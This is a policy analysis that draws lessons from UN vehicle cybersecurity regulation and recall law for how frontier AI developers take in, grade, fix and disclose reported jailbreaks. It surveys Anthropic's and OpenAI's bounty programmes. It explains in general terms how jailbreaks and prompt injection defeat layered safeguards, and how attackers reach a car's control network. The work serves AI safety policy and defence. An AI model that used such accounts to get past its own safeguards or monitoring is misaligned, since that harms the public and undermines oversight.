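# What vehicle cybersecurity regulation suggests for handling disclosed AI model vulnerabilities

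## Connected cars, AI jailbreaks and the steps for handling a reported flaw

Vehicle cybersecurity regulation requires carmakers to protect the computers in their vehicles against attack, before sale and for as long as the vehicles stay on the road. In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries, a carmaker must run an audited security management system, respond to flaws found in cars it has already sold, and control how it delivers software updates.

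Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also receive reports of flaws in products already in public use. One important kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. The procedure for handling such reports is far less settled than it is for cars. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry had no consensus even on how to describe a jailbreak's severity.

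Few published sources compare the handling of reported flaws in cars and in AI models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) proposed disclosure programmes for AI flaws, but based them on the software industry's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Judging which of the carmakers' duties would improve the handling of a reported jailbreak, and which would not fit, therefore rests mostly on inference from the vehicle rules and the AI developers' own documents.

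### How an attacker could reach a connected car

A modern car has a network of small computers called electronic control units. One unit may run the brakes, another the door locks, another the entertainment screen. A car can have up to 150 of these units and about 100 million lines of code, according to Forensic Magazine's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles*. The units exchange messages over internal networks, most often using a protocol called CAN (Controller Area Network).

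A connected car also exchanges data with outside networks, usually over a mobile connection to the maker's servers. These servers let the owner unlock the doors from a phone and let the maker collect diagnostic data or send new software.

An attacker outside the car needs several steps to reach the steering. The first is to find an entry point, which can be the mobile connection, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, or a device the owner has plugged in, such as an insurer's tracking dongle. Any program in the car that listens for network traffic is a possible opening, and scans of production cars have found such programs, including a debugging tool. Often the attacker then controls only a unit that cannot control driving, such as the entertainment screen. The attacker must then cross from that unit to the network that carries driving commands and send forged messages there.

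In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives two examples of what forged messages could do. A false command to the traction control could apply the brakes when neither the driver nor any safety system intended it. A false speed reading could make other units treat a moving car as stationary. NHTSA also suggests that makers allow certain repair functions, such as switching off a brake, only at low speed, and a car that misreads its own speed could presumably lose that protection. The researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that the danger is real when they broke into a Jeep over the internet in 2015.

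The locks can be an easier target. An unlock request from a phone app normally passes through the maker's server, which then sends the command to the car. Anyone who can impersonate or break into the server can unlock the car without access to the network that carries braking and steering commands.

NHTSA's main technical advice is to separate the units with wireless connections from those that control steering, brakes and propulsion, and to put a gateway between them that passes only messages on an approved list. It also advises that a password or key taken from one car should not give access to any other. Cars of one model share their software, so an attack that exploits a flaw over a wireless link can spread quickly from one vehicle to many. The average vehicle stays on the road for more than a decade, which leaves ample time for someone to find a flaw after production has ended.

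### Approval before sale, or recall after it

Countries bring cars under safety law in two main ways, and the choice determines whether an official examines a maker's security before the first flaw report or only after it.

Type approval is the official permission that a vehicle design must receive before sale, given to designs that meet set rules. Its international basis is a 1958 agreement, the latest revision of which was published by the United Nations (2016). An approval authority in one member country examines a type of vehicle and declares that it conforms to a given UN regulation. The maker then certifies that each vehicle it puts on the market is identical to the approved type. Every other country that applies the same regulation must accept the approval without further tests. If the vehicles later turn out not to meet the technical requirements, the country that gave the approval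 must ensure that the maker corrects them within three months, or withdraw the approval. This deadline can be extended once, by up to three months. In the meantime, other countries may ban the sale and use of the vehicles.

Two regulations under this agreement deal with cybersecurity. UN Regulation No. 155 requires the audited security management system, and UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The EU's cybersecurity requirement took effect for new types of ordinary cars in July 2022 and for existing types in July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. Great Britain made both regulations mandatory for new types from 1 June 2026, according to the agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). Newsfile reported that Japan had said it planned to apply them as soon as they entered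 into force in January 2021.

The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the law requires them to use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). NHTSA checks afterwards through a compliance testing programme it has run since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, describes the American system as trust first and verification second, and the UN system as the reverse. The council says many makers find the American system stricter because NHTSA can test any new car from a dealer's lot and fine the maker if it fails.

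That argument is weak for cybersecurity, whatever its merit for brakes or headlamps. NHTSA's cybersecurity document is "non-binding and voluntary", so a spot check against the federal standards does not test whether a maker has followed it. Recall law, however, is binding. A maker that finds a safety defect, or learns from NHTSA that it has one, must notify owners and remedy it. This duty applies even where no specific standard exists, and a software flaw that lets a stranger apply the brakes would plausibly trigger it, though one that only exposed the owner's location probably would not. American law therefore requires makers to remedy the worst cybersecurity flaws once somebody has found them, but largely leaves it to makers to decide how to prepare for them.

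AI developers are subject to both voluntary commitments and new laws. OpenAI (2026) published a framework that compares its practices with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has voluntarily promised the US government early access to some new models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

### A model's safeguards and what a jailbreak does to them

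Developers protect frontier models with layers of safeguards, assuming that each layer will sometimes fail. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a well-documented example.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The next layer consists of safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check both the request and the answer, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. When that happens on Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model takes the request instead. The developer also searches records of past use for patterns of misuse. Access limits determine who can use a model. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms on the same day, as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Coulton (2025),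 in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg item, reported that OpenAI also planned to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack".

The classifiers' task is the hardest, because many requests about computer security could come from an attacker or a defender. For example, someone might look for a weakness in a program to repair it or to exploit it. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted such requests into four groups, ranging from uses it always intends to block, such as writing ransomware, to harmless ones, such as debugging. As a safety margin, it set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This causes over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests, and Anthropic accepted more of it for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

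A jailbreak defeats the safeguards that operate during the conversation, which are refusal training and the classifiers. How much harm follows depends on what those safeguards were blocking. Many jailbreaks only get the model to do something inside the safety margin, which Anthropic considers minor. Others release only one specific harmful behaviour, so the attacker still lacks help with the rest of the attack. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Since a serious attack usually takes several different steps, one method that covers them all is far more useful to an attacker than a collection of narrow ones.

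Even a universal jailbreak leaves monitoring and access limits in place. Strangers can't jailbreak a model that only trusted partners can reach. The developer may also notice the misuse and act against the account, though possibly only after the model has given the answer.

Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model Fable 5 by 30 June 2026. It said that before the launch, its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The company still expects more jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against them. NHTSA similarly tells carmakers that they cannot foresee every attack on vehicles and should prepare to respond. This shared expectation is the best reason to compare the two fields.

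Vehicle cybersecurity definitions of "vulnerability" differ in how well they cover AI jailbreaks. NHTSA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit to gain unauthorised access to a system's resources. That fits a jailbreak badly, since the person typing the prompt usually has a valid account. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) defines it more broadly, as a weakness of "an asset or mitigation" that a threat can exploit. A safeguard is a mitigation, so this wording covers jailbreaks, although the regulation itself applies only to vehicles.

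### Coordinated disclosure and the handling steps

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after it is fixed or after an agreed period, called the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that connects people who find software flaws with the companies responsible for them, has done this work since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating who receives it, and telling the public about the flaw and its fix.

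The argument for this approach depends on timing. CERT/CC warns that announcing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists. But if the flaw is never disclosed, the people who run the affected systems cannot protect themselves against it. CERT/CC calls disclosure "a process, not an event" and does not think any formula balances these risks perfectly.

Jailbreaks complicate the timing of publication. Longpre points out that jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer between companies' AI systems. A developer that publishes after fixing its own system may therefore describe a method that still works on a rival's model.

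CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapted from an international standard, begins with discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, and remediation. Car regulation adds preparation before any report exists and, at the end, action by an authority when the company's own handling fails. The combined process has eight steps and suits both car flaws and jailbreaks.

1. Prepare. The company assigns responsibility, opens a channel for reports and writes down its procedures.
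2. Take in. An outside finder submits a report, and the company confirms that the flaw is real.
3. Grade. Staff judge how much harm the flaw could do and how soon, and rank it against other reports.
4. Notify. The company tells others who share the flaw or must guard against it. For a carmaker these include parts suppliers, for an AI developer perhaps its competitors, and for both the authorities.
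5. Fix. A carmaker has to change software in vehicles that other people own. An AI developer can often retrain a classifier on its own servers.
6. Check. Someone tests whether the fix stops the reported attack and close variants of it, and whether it has broken anything else, for instance by increasing over-blocking.
7. Publish. The company and the finder decide when to make the flaw public and in how much detail.
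8. Intervene. If the handling fails, an authority can order a recall, stop sales or restrict access.

Governments sometimes act before the earlier steps are complete. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass its safeguards. The model stayed offline for all users until 1 July.

The order of the other steps can change too. Anthropic has said it will start preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, so part of the fix could come before notification. If a supplier wrote the flawed code, a carmaker may have to contact the supplier before it can grade the flaw.

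## The security management system that must exist before any report arrives

Before a carmaker may sell a new type of car under UN Regulation No. 155, it must satisfy an approval authority that it already has staff and procedures to handle reported flaws. These form its cyber security management system (CSMS). New laws in the United States and the EU push the largest AI developers to write down comparable procedures, but a developer can release a model even if no authority has approved its procedures.

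### The processes a carmaker must have

Paragraph 7.2.2.2 of the Regulation lists what the system must contain. A manufacturer needs processes for managing cybersecurity inside the company, identifying risks to its vehicles, assessing and treating those risks, and verifying that it has managed them properly. It must also test its vehicles, keep its risk assessment current, and supply data that helps analysts investigate attacks. The most important item for someone handling a reported flaw is (g), which covers monitoring for attacks and vulnerabilities, responding to them, and assessing whether existing protections still work against newly discovered ones.

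When it looks for risks, the maker must consider the list of threats in Annex 5 of the Regulation and any other relevant threats. The list includes employees who abuse their access to the maker's servers, stolen cryptographic keys that let an attacker sign a false update, and debugging ports that developers left in the finished product. The maker chooses its own method for scoring the risks.

A company could satisfy such a list on paper, so a lot depends on how auditors interpret it. Italy's transport ministry (2022) set out its approach in *Methods and criteria*, drawing on a UN document that interprets the Regulation. A carmaker fails the requirement on managing risks if risks stay unresolved on a register for long periods while senior staff put off a decision. It fails the requirement on company processes if staff routinely bypass them to meet business goals. It also fails on testing if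 it assumes its cars are secure because nobody has found a problem yet. An AI developer that had a well-written jailbreak procedure but suspended it before every product launch would fail an audit under these criteria.

Paragraph 7.2.2.3 comes closest to a repair deadline. Threats and vulnerabilities that require a response from the maker must be mitigated "within a reasonable timeframe", but the Regulation gives no number of days. Under the Italian criteria, the maker sets its own deadlines based on how serious the flaw is, and must be able to justify them. Deadlines can vary by situation, but they should cover both the decision on how to respond and the response itself. The maker must also explain how it checks that staff meet them.

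Makers that set their own deadlines can choose generous ones and defend them, but a single legal limit would probably work worse. Engineers can sometimes block an attack on a server within hours, while new brake software needs testing before release. Jailbreak fixes vary too. A developer may be able to block one known prompt quickly but need much longer to retrain a classifier against a family of similar prompts. A duty to set deadlines, justify them and show whether staff met them would therefore suit AI developers better than a fixed number of days.

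Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires continual monitoring that includes cars after their first registration. The maker must be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly on consent. Paragraph 7.3.7 therefore requires each vehicle type to have features that support this monitoring and the later analysis of attacks. The maker should also monitor sources beyond the cars themselves, such as social media, which the Italian criteria mention. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor it more easily because every request passes through its servers, although it too has to decide how much private conversation to store and inspect. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, receives no such records from other people's computers.

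Suppliers write much of a car's software, but the Vehicle Certification Agency points out that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the Regulation. Paragraph 7.2.2.5 therefore requires manufacturers to show how they manage their dependence on suppliers and service providers. Manufacturers do this mainly through contracts. A manufacturer fails this part of the Italian audit if its relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements. The audit criteria allow for the difficulty a manufacturer may have in binding companies further down the supply chain than its suppliers' own suppliers.

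British officials pointed out a gap in these supplier rules in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Companies that operate fleets of automated vehicles are the manufacturer's customers, so the supplier rules do not cover them. Yet an attacker who broke into an operator's systems could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. The officials suggested that manufacturers should tell operators about the risks and the minimum security expected of them. The gap would matter even more for AI, because many businesses build products on a developer's model, and a developer that copied only the supplier clause would not cover these businesses.

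### How the company certificate and the vehicle approval depend on each other

The authority examines the maker and the vehicle type separately. The maker first applies for a Certificate of Compliance for its CSMS, submitting a description of the system and a signed declaration that it will maintain the necessary processes. If the maker passes the audit, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must hold a valid certificate relevant to the vehicle type before it can obtain approval for that type.

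The Italian ministry allows its auditors up to six days to review the documents and up to five days on site. They score each requirement 0, 1 or 2. A company passes if it has no zeros and averages at least 1.7, which means it needs full marks on at least 70% of the requirements. If it has no zeros but averages at least 1.4 and below 1.7, it takes corrective action and is audited again. Italy also audits certificate holders at least once every twelve months, whereas the Regulation only gives authorities the power to check at any time.

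A certificate does not prove that any particular car is secure, so for each vehicle type the maker must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, apply proportionate protections and, under paragraph 7.3.6, test whether they work before approval. The authority or its testing body then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated as high. The authority must refuse approval if the maker's own testing was inadequate. Approval therefore requires both a certificate for the maker and adequate protection for the vehicle type.

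After approval, paragraph 7.4.1 requires the maker to report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including relevant information on new attacks. The maker must also confirm that the protections on its vehicles are still effective. The authority verifies this information and can require the maker to fix any protection it finds ineffective. If the reporting or the response is insufficient, paragraph 7.4.2 lets the authority withdraw the certificate. Paragraph 6.8 requires the authority to withdraw it when the maker no longer meets the Regulation's requirements.

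Under paragraph 6.11, the expiry or withdrawal of a maker's certificate counts as a change to the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it, and the authority may then withdraw those approvals too. A maker that repeatedly ignored reports about one car could, in principle, lose permission to sell several others. This is the Regulation's strongest incentive for handling reports well, and AI law has no close equivalent. Under a similar rule, a developer's permission to release its next model would depend partly on how it had dealt with jailbreaks of the last one.

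The link weakens when one country's authority certifies the company and another's approves the car. Germany said in March 2026 that one such case had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). The authority approving the car may find it hard to judge whether the company applied its procedures to that car if it has never audited the company, and the authority that did the audit may know little about the car.

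Five European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, responded by proposing that the same authority issue both documents. Industry groups objected that several authorities would then have to approve the same management system, and that the legal consequences would be unclear if somebody challenged a certificate. They wanted authorities to be able to accept each other's certificates by agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) records that in September 2026 the UN's working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) adopted an amended version of the proposal and sent it forward for a vote in March 2027.

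### What the Regulation leaves to others

The Regulation does not require makers to open a channel through which the public can report flaws. The Italian criteria expect makers to investigate alerts from third parties and act on them, but they don't require such a channel either. A company could probably obtain a certificate without telling independent researchers which department to contact. This is a serious omission in a law that depends so heavily on makers learning about new vulnerabilities, and AI developers would have good reason not to copy it.

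The Regulation also gives little detail on how staff should carry out each process. Most makers can turn to ISO/SAE 21434 for that. The standard sets engineering requirements for managing cyber risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning (ISO, 2021). The Vehicle Certification Agency considers it a close match for the Regulation, and the Italian criteria let makers base their evidence on it in most parts of the audit. Neither the agency nor the Italian authority requires certification to the standard.

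Under Clause 8 of the standard, staff monitor sources of cybersecurity information and evaluate whether an event reveals a weakness in one of their products. They then analyse whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, and manage any vulnerability they confirm. Other clauses cover responding to incidents (13), dividing work with suppliers (7) and assessing threats and risks (15). These steps let a maker show an auditor how a piece of news, such as a conference talk about a Bluetooth chip, led to a decision. An AI developer could similarly record how a public post about a jailbreak led it to change a classifier or do nothing.

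*Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025) describes work on a revision of the standard that would extend existing concepts and add guidance. ISO is also preparing a new edition of its guidelines for auditing a CSMS, which cover the skills auditors need.

Authorities can still reach different results from the same evidence. The Regulation therefore requires each authority to share its assessment methods with the others before granting its first approval. The others then have 14 days to comment. The Regulation doesn't set a common pass mark, and Italy set its threshold of 1.7 itself. Several delegations have also opposed extending the automatic recognition of vehicle approvals to management-system certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

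China raised a similar problem in 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022) records China's expert telling GRVA that the lack of pass or fail criteria made it difficult to draft a national standard based on the Regulation. China's mandatory standard, GB 44495, appeared in 2024 and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It combines requirements for a management system with specific technical requirements and test methods. Specific tests make results easier to compare, but they can become outdated as attacks change. That risk would be greater for AI safeguards, because new ways of prompting a model appear far more often than new ways of attacking a car's systems.

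### Who protects a car after production ends

The CSMS must cover the post-production phase, which lasts until no vehicle of the type is still in operation. Some cars run for decades, so this commitment has no fixed end date. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis such duties have once production has stopped, which authority they concern, and what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business. A regulator can threaten to stop sales of a current model, but that threat has no effect once the model is no longer sold, and a bankrupt company has no other models whose sales the regulator could stop.

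*End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)*, a 2025 paper by the German carmakers' association (VDA), argued that providing support until the last car leaves the road is not feasible in practice. Suppliers of standard software usually support it for a limited period, and old hardware may not be able to run newer protections. Long support also keeps scarce specialists working with outdated tools. The VDA proposed that each manufacturer set an end-of-support date, which could differ between parts that affect driving, parts with online connections and parts whose online functions are optional. After that date, the manufacturer would only have to observe its products passively, as part of its general duty to monitor them.

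The motoring club ADAC and seven other associations rejected this idea in *Cybersecurity im Fahrzeugbestand sichern* (2026). They argued that ending security support would in effect end the car's life, at a time the manufacturer chooses and at the owner's expense. They said manufacturers should not be free to decide this for themselves.

A carmaker cannot patch a component indefinitely if nobody maintains the software inside it. But if each maker could choose its own date for ending support, it would have less reason to demand longer support from its suppliers or to fit hardware with room for later updates. The UN interpretation of the Regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing a maker's procedures to cover the end of support, which can include disconnecting functions that are not mandatory. An owner might then lose the phone app but keep a car that is safe to drive.

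AI developers face a milder version of the problem. A developer can retire a model it hosts, but it cannot retire copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those copies are like cars still on the road after production has ended, except that the developer often has no way to contact the people running them.

### The withdrawal of the petrol Macan

The Regulation's most visible effect so far is that several older models are no longer sold in Europe. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan, a sport utility vehicle launched in 2014, in the EU in spring 2024. It told Autocar that the main reason was the EU's General Safety Regulation, which brought the UN cybersecurity rules into force there, and that it would not convert the car's platform to comply (*Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end*, 2023). The Macan was still popular, with 20,117 sales in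 Europe during 2023 by the time of Autocar's report.

Porsche also withdrew its petrol Boxster and Cayman sports cars, and Volkswagen dropped the Up small car and the T6.1 van, as Kaufmann (2024) reported in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, said the alternative was a completely new electronic architecture, which "would simply be too expensive". Mercedes-Benz said the rules had no effect on its range.

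Cost kept these cars from complying more than technical limits did. The Regulation has easier terms for types first approved before July 2024. Their makers could show that they had adequately considered cybersecurity during development, and could use alternative protections where the listed ones were not technically feasible. The companies still judged the work not worthwhile for models near the end of their lives. Kaufmann also quoted a Volkswagen spokeswoman who gave the T6.1's short remaining life as the reason for not investing.

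The effect on sales lasted into 2025, when Porsche's deliveries fell by 16% in Germany and 13% in the rest of Europe. In *Porsche delivers 279,449 sports cars to customers in 2025*, Volkswagen Group attributed the declines partly to supply gaps for the petrol Macan and the 718 series, which includes the Boxster and Cayman.

The withdrawals prove that the rule could stop sales of profitable products, but not that it made anyone safer. Porsche delivered 64,517 petrol Macans in 2024 and kept offering the model in most countries outside the EU. The cars already on European roads stayed there, and the Regulation's monitoring duties probably do not cover them because Porsche never converted their platform to comply.

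Audit results and the annual reports would provide better evidence, but the Regulation does not require anyone to publish them. Authorities exchange approval documents through DETA, a secure database that held about 153,300 approvals under all the UN vehicle rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Outsiders therefore cannot readily find out how quickly makers fix flaws, how often audits fail or whether certified companies handle reports better than others. Anyone who proposes a similar system for AI should acknowledge that its benefits for cars remain largely unmeasured.

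A comparable rule would probably remove fewer AI models from sale. A developer can often put a new safety classifier in front of an old model without rebuilding the model, while Volkswagen would have had to replace the whole car's electronics.

### What AI developers must have in place

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish, follow and at least once a year review a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and respond to critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

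The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and no official has to approve them. The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A framework could comply with the Act and contain almost nothing on how staff should handle an ordinary jailbreak report.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents by set deadlines.

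The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attack, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers must show compliance, either through the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means.

The safety and security chapter of the code resembles the car rules more closely than either state law does. A developer that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office its risk framework and a report on each model. The developer also monitors models after release and, with some exceptions, brings in independent evaluators. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, while carmakers must report yearly. The code lists public reporting channels and bug bounties among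 suitable ways to monitor a model, which is more guidance than the car Regulation gives on this point.

American developers have also made a voluntary promise that resembles the company audit. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. The content of the standards matters more than this order, because if they do not mention reported jailbreaks, an auditor could approve a company's controls without looking at how it handles those reports.

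The table below lists the main paragraphs of the car Regulation and the duties inferred from them for a model developer. "Law" refers to the EU's AI Act and the two state laws, and "voluntary" includes the EU code and the White House accord.

| Paragraph | Carmaker's duty | Equivalent for a model developer | Status for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2.2.1 | Run the CSMS until the last vehicle of the type is out of use | Maintain safeguards and response staff for as long as people can use the model | Partly law: the EU's risk duties continue after release; the state laws have no explicit equivalent |
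| 7.2.2.2 (a)–(d), (f) | Manage cybersecurity, treat risks and keep the assessment current | Write, follow and revise a framework that covers failed safeguards | Law in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027, but only for severe risks |
| 7.2.2.2 (e), 7.3.6 | Test protections before approval | Try to break the safeguards before release and record the results | Law in the EU; California requires developers to describe their assessments |
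| 7.2.2.2 (g), 7.2.2.4 | Monitor continually and respond | Look for new jailbreaks in reports, public posts and usage records | Voluntary, through the EU code and company policies |
| 7.2.2.2 (h), 7.3.7 | Provide data for analysing attacks | Keep enough records to reconstruct a jailbreak and find others who used it | Voluntary |
| 7.2.2.3 | Mitigate within a reasonable timeframe | Set, justify and meet a deadline for each level of severity | Absent |
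| 7.2.2.5 | Manage dependence on suppliers | Agree on responsibilities with cloud hosts and with businesses that build on the model | Absent as a specific duty; companies can use contracts |
| 6.5, 6.7 | Pass an audit and renew the certificate every three years | Have an outside auditor examine how the company handles reports | Voluntary under the White House accord; no official certificate |
| 7.3.1 | Hold a valid certificate before a vehicle type gains approval | Hold a valid certificate before releasing a new model | Absent |
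| 7.4.1 | Report yearly and confirm that protections still work | Retest safeguards against new jailbreaks and report the results to an authority | Voluntary: the EU code requires regular model reports from those who sign it |
| 6.8, 7.4.2 | Remedy ineffective protections or risk losing the certificate | Correct failed safeguards or risk limits on releases | Law in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model; the state laws rely on fines |

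## Taking in reports from outside researchers

Several large carmakers began accepting flaw reports from outsiders years before UN Regulation No. 155 took effect, although no law required them to. Each of their programmes left something out, and AI developers' programmes today have most of the same omissions.

### How carmakers came to accept reports

People who studied car software in the early 2010s risked a lawsuit. Carmakers protect the software in control units with digital locks, and US copyright law forbids breaking them, even on a car the researcher owns, unless an exemption applies. Around the time of the Jeep attack in 2015, the US government granted an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired vehicles. The exemption is temporary, so the government has to keep renewing it. It did not protect researchers from computer-crime law or require carmakers to read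 their reports.

Tesla was among the first carmakers to pay for reports. Its bounty initially covered its websites and later its cars. Tesla then added a safe harbour, promising not to pursue approved researchers under computer-crime or copyright law if they followed its rules. It also promised to try to restore a car whose software failed during testing. These promises covered only researchers and cars that Tesla had registered in advance.

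General Motors opened a disclosure programme soon after the Jeep attack. It promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules, but at first it paid them nothing. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, started a paid programme within months, though its rewards were small for research that could take months.

While a vehicle security researcher may have to buy a car or break a copyright lock, a jailbreak researcher needs an account, which the developer can close. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. General Motors' promise dealt only with lawsuits, so a similar promise from an AI developer wouldn't protect a researcher from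 losing the account.

### What AI developers accept today

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). By May 2025, it was offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers apply for an invitation, and the first round tested classifiers Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic said it limited the number of researchers so that it could give timely feedback.

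Finding a universal jailbreak takes a lot of searching, at least against a well-defended system. Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, described in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system, but only four teams earned rewards, which totalled $55,000. One team passed every level with a single universal jailbreak, and another came close. A programme that admits only a few dozen people might have missed both teams.

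Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreak reports related to cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported the plan for this channel when the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic later launched it on HackerOne. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to share specified information. Researchers may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel covers only Fable 5.

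Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes, since the government had just forced the model offline over a cyber jailbreak. The nature of the harm may also play a part, because a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once its owner repairs it, while instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. That would justify stricter secrecy for CBRN findings, but not refusing to hear from people who haven't been invited.

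Anthropic does let uninvited people report other jailbreaks by email, but two of its policies give different addresses. One is the policy for its public security bounty, whose current version dates from May 2026, and the other is its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). In both, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue researchers who comply with the policy. But the bounty policy puts jailbreaks outside the bounty's scope and excludes them from rewards, and the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models from the vulnerabilities it covers, so a jailbreak researcher cannot be sure that either promise applies. Neither policy includes a promise to leave the researcher's account open.

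OpenAI divides its programmes differently. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, pays for reports of several kinds of misuse specific to AI (OpenAI, 2026). One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of another person's AI agent. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account restrictions, but it excludes jailbreaks.

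OpenAI directs reports of biological jailbreaks to its private Bio Bounty, which it made permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). The company doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them.

These two programmes leave a large gap in coverage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. The jailbreak would not have qualified for the Bio Bounty, and the public bounty could have accepted it only under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other routes to user harm case by case. A finder reading the rules could reasonably conclude that OpenAI did not want the report.

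Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer outside researchers less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, any vulnerability programmes these companies run exclude jailbreaks and focus on traditional flaws, such as those that give access to other users' accounts. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, and SpaceXAI directs them to an email address.

The table compares the terms. A dash means that neither the company documents discussed here nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article gives the term.

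| Programme | Who may report | Harms covered | Pay | Secrecy | Legal protection | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN programme | Invited researchers | Universal CBRN jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | — | Timely feedback, no deadline |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA; finder and company agree when to publish | — | Review, no deadline |
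| Anthropic, email reports | Anyone | Any jailbreak or safety problem | None offered | Unclear for jailbreaks | Unclear for jailbreaks | Three business days for security flaws; unclear for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls; not jailbreaks | Yes, amounts not announced | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biological harm | $50,000 | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications | — | — |
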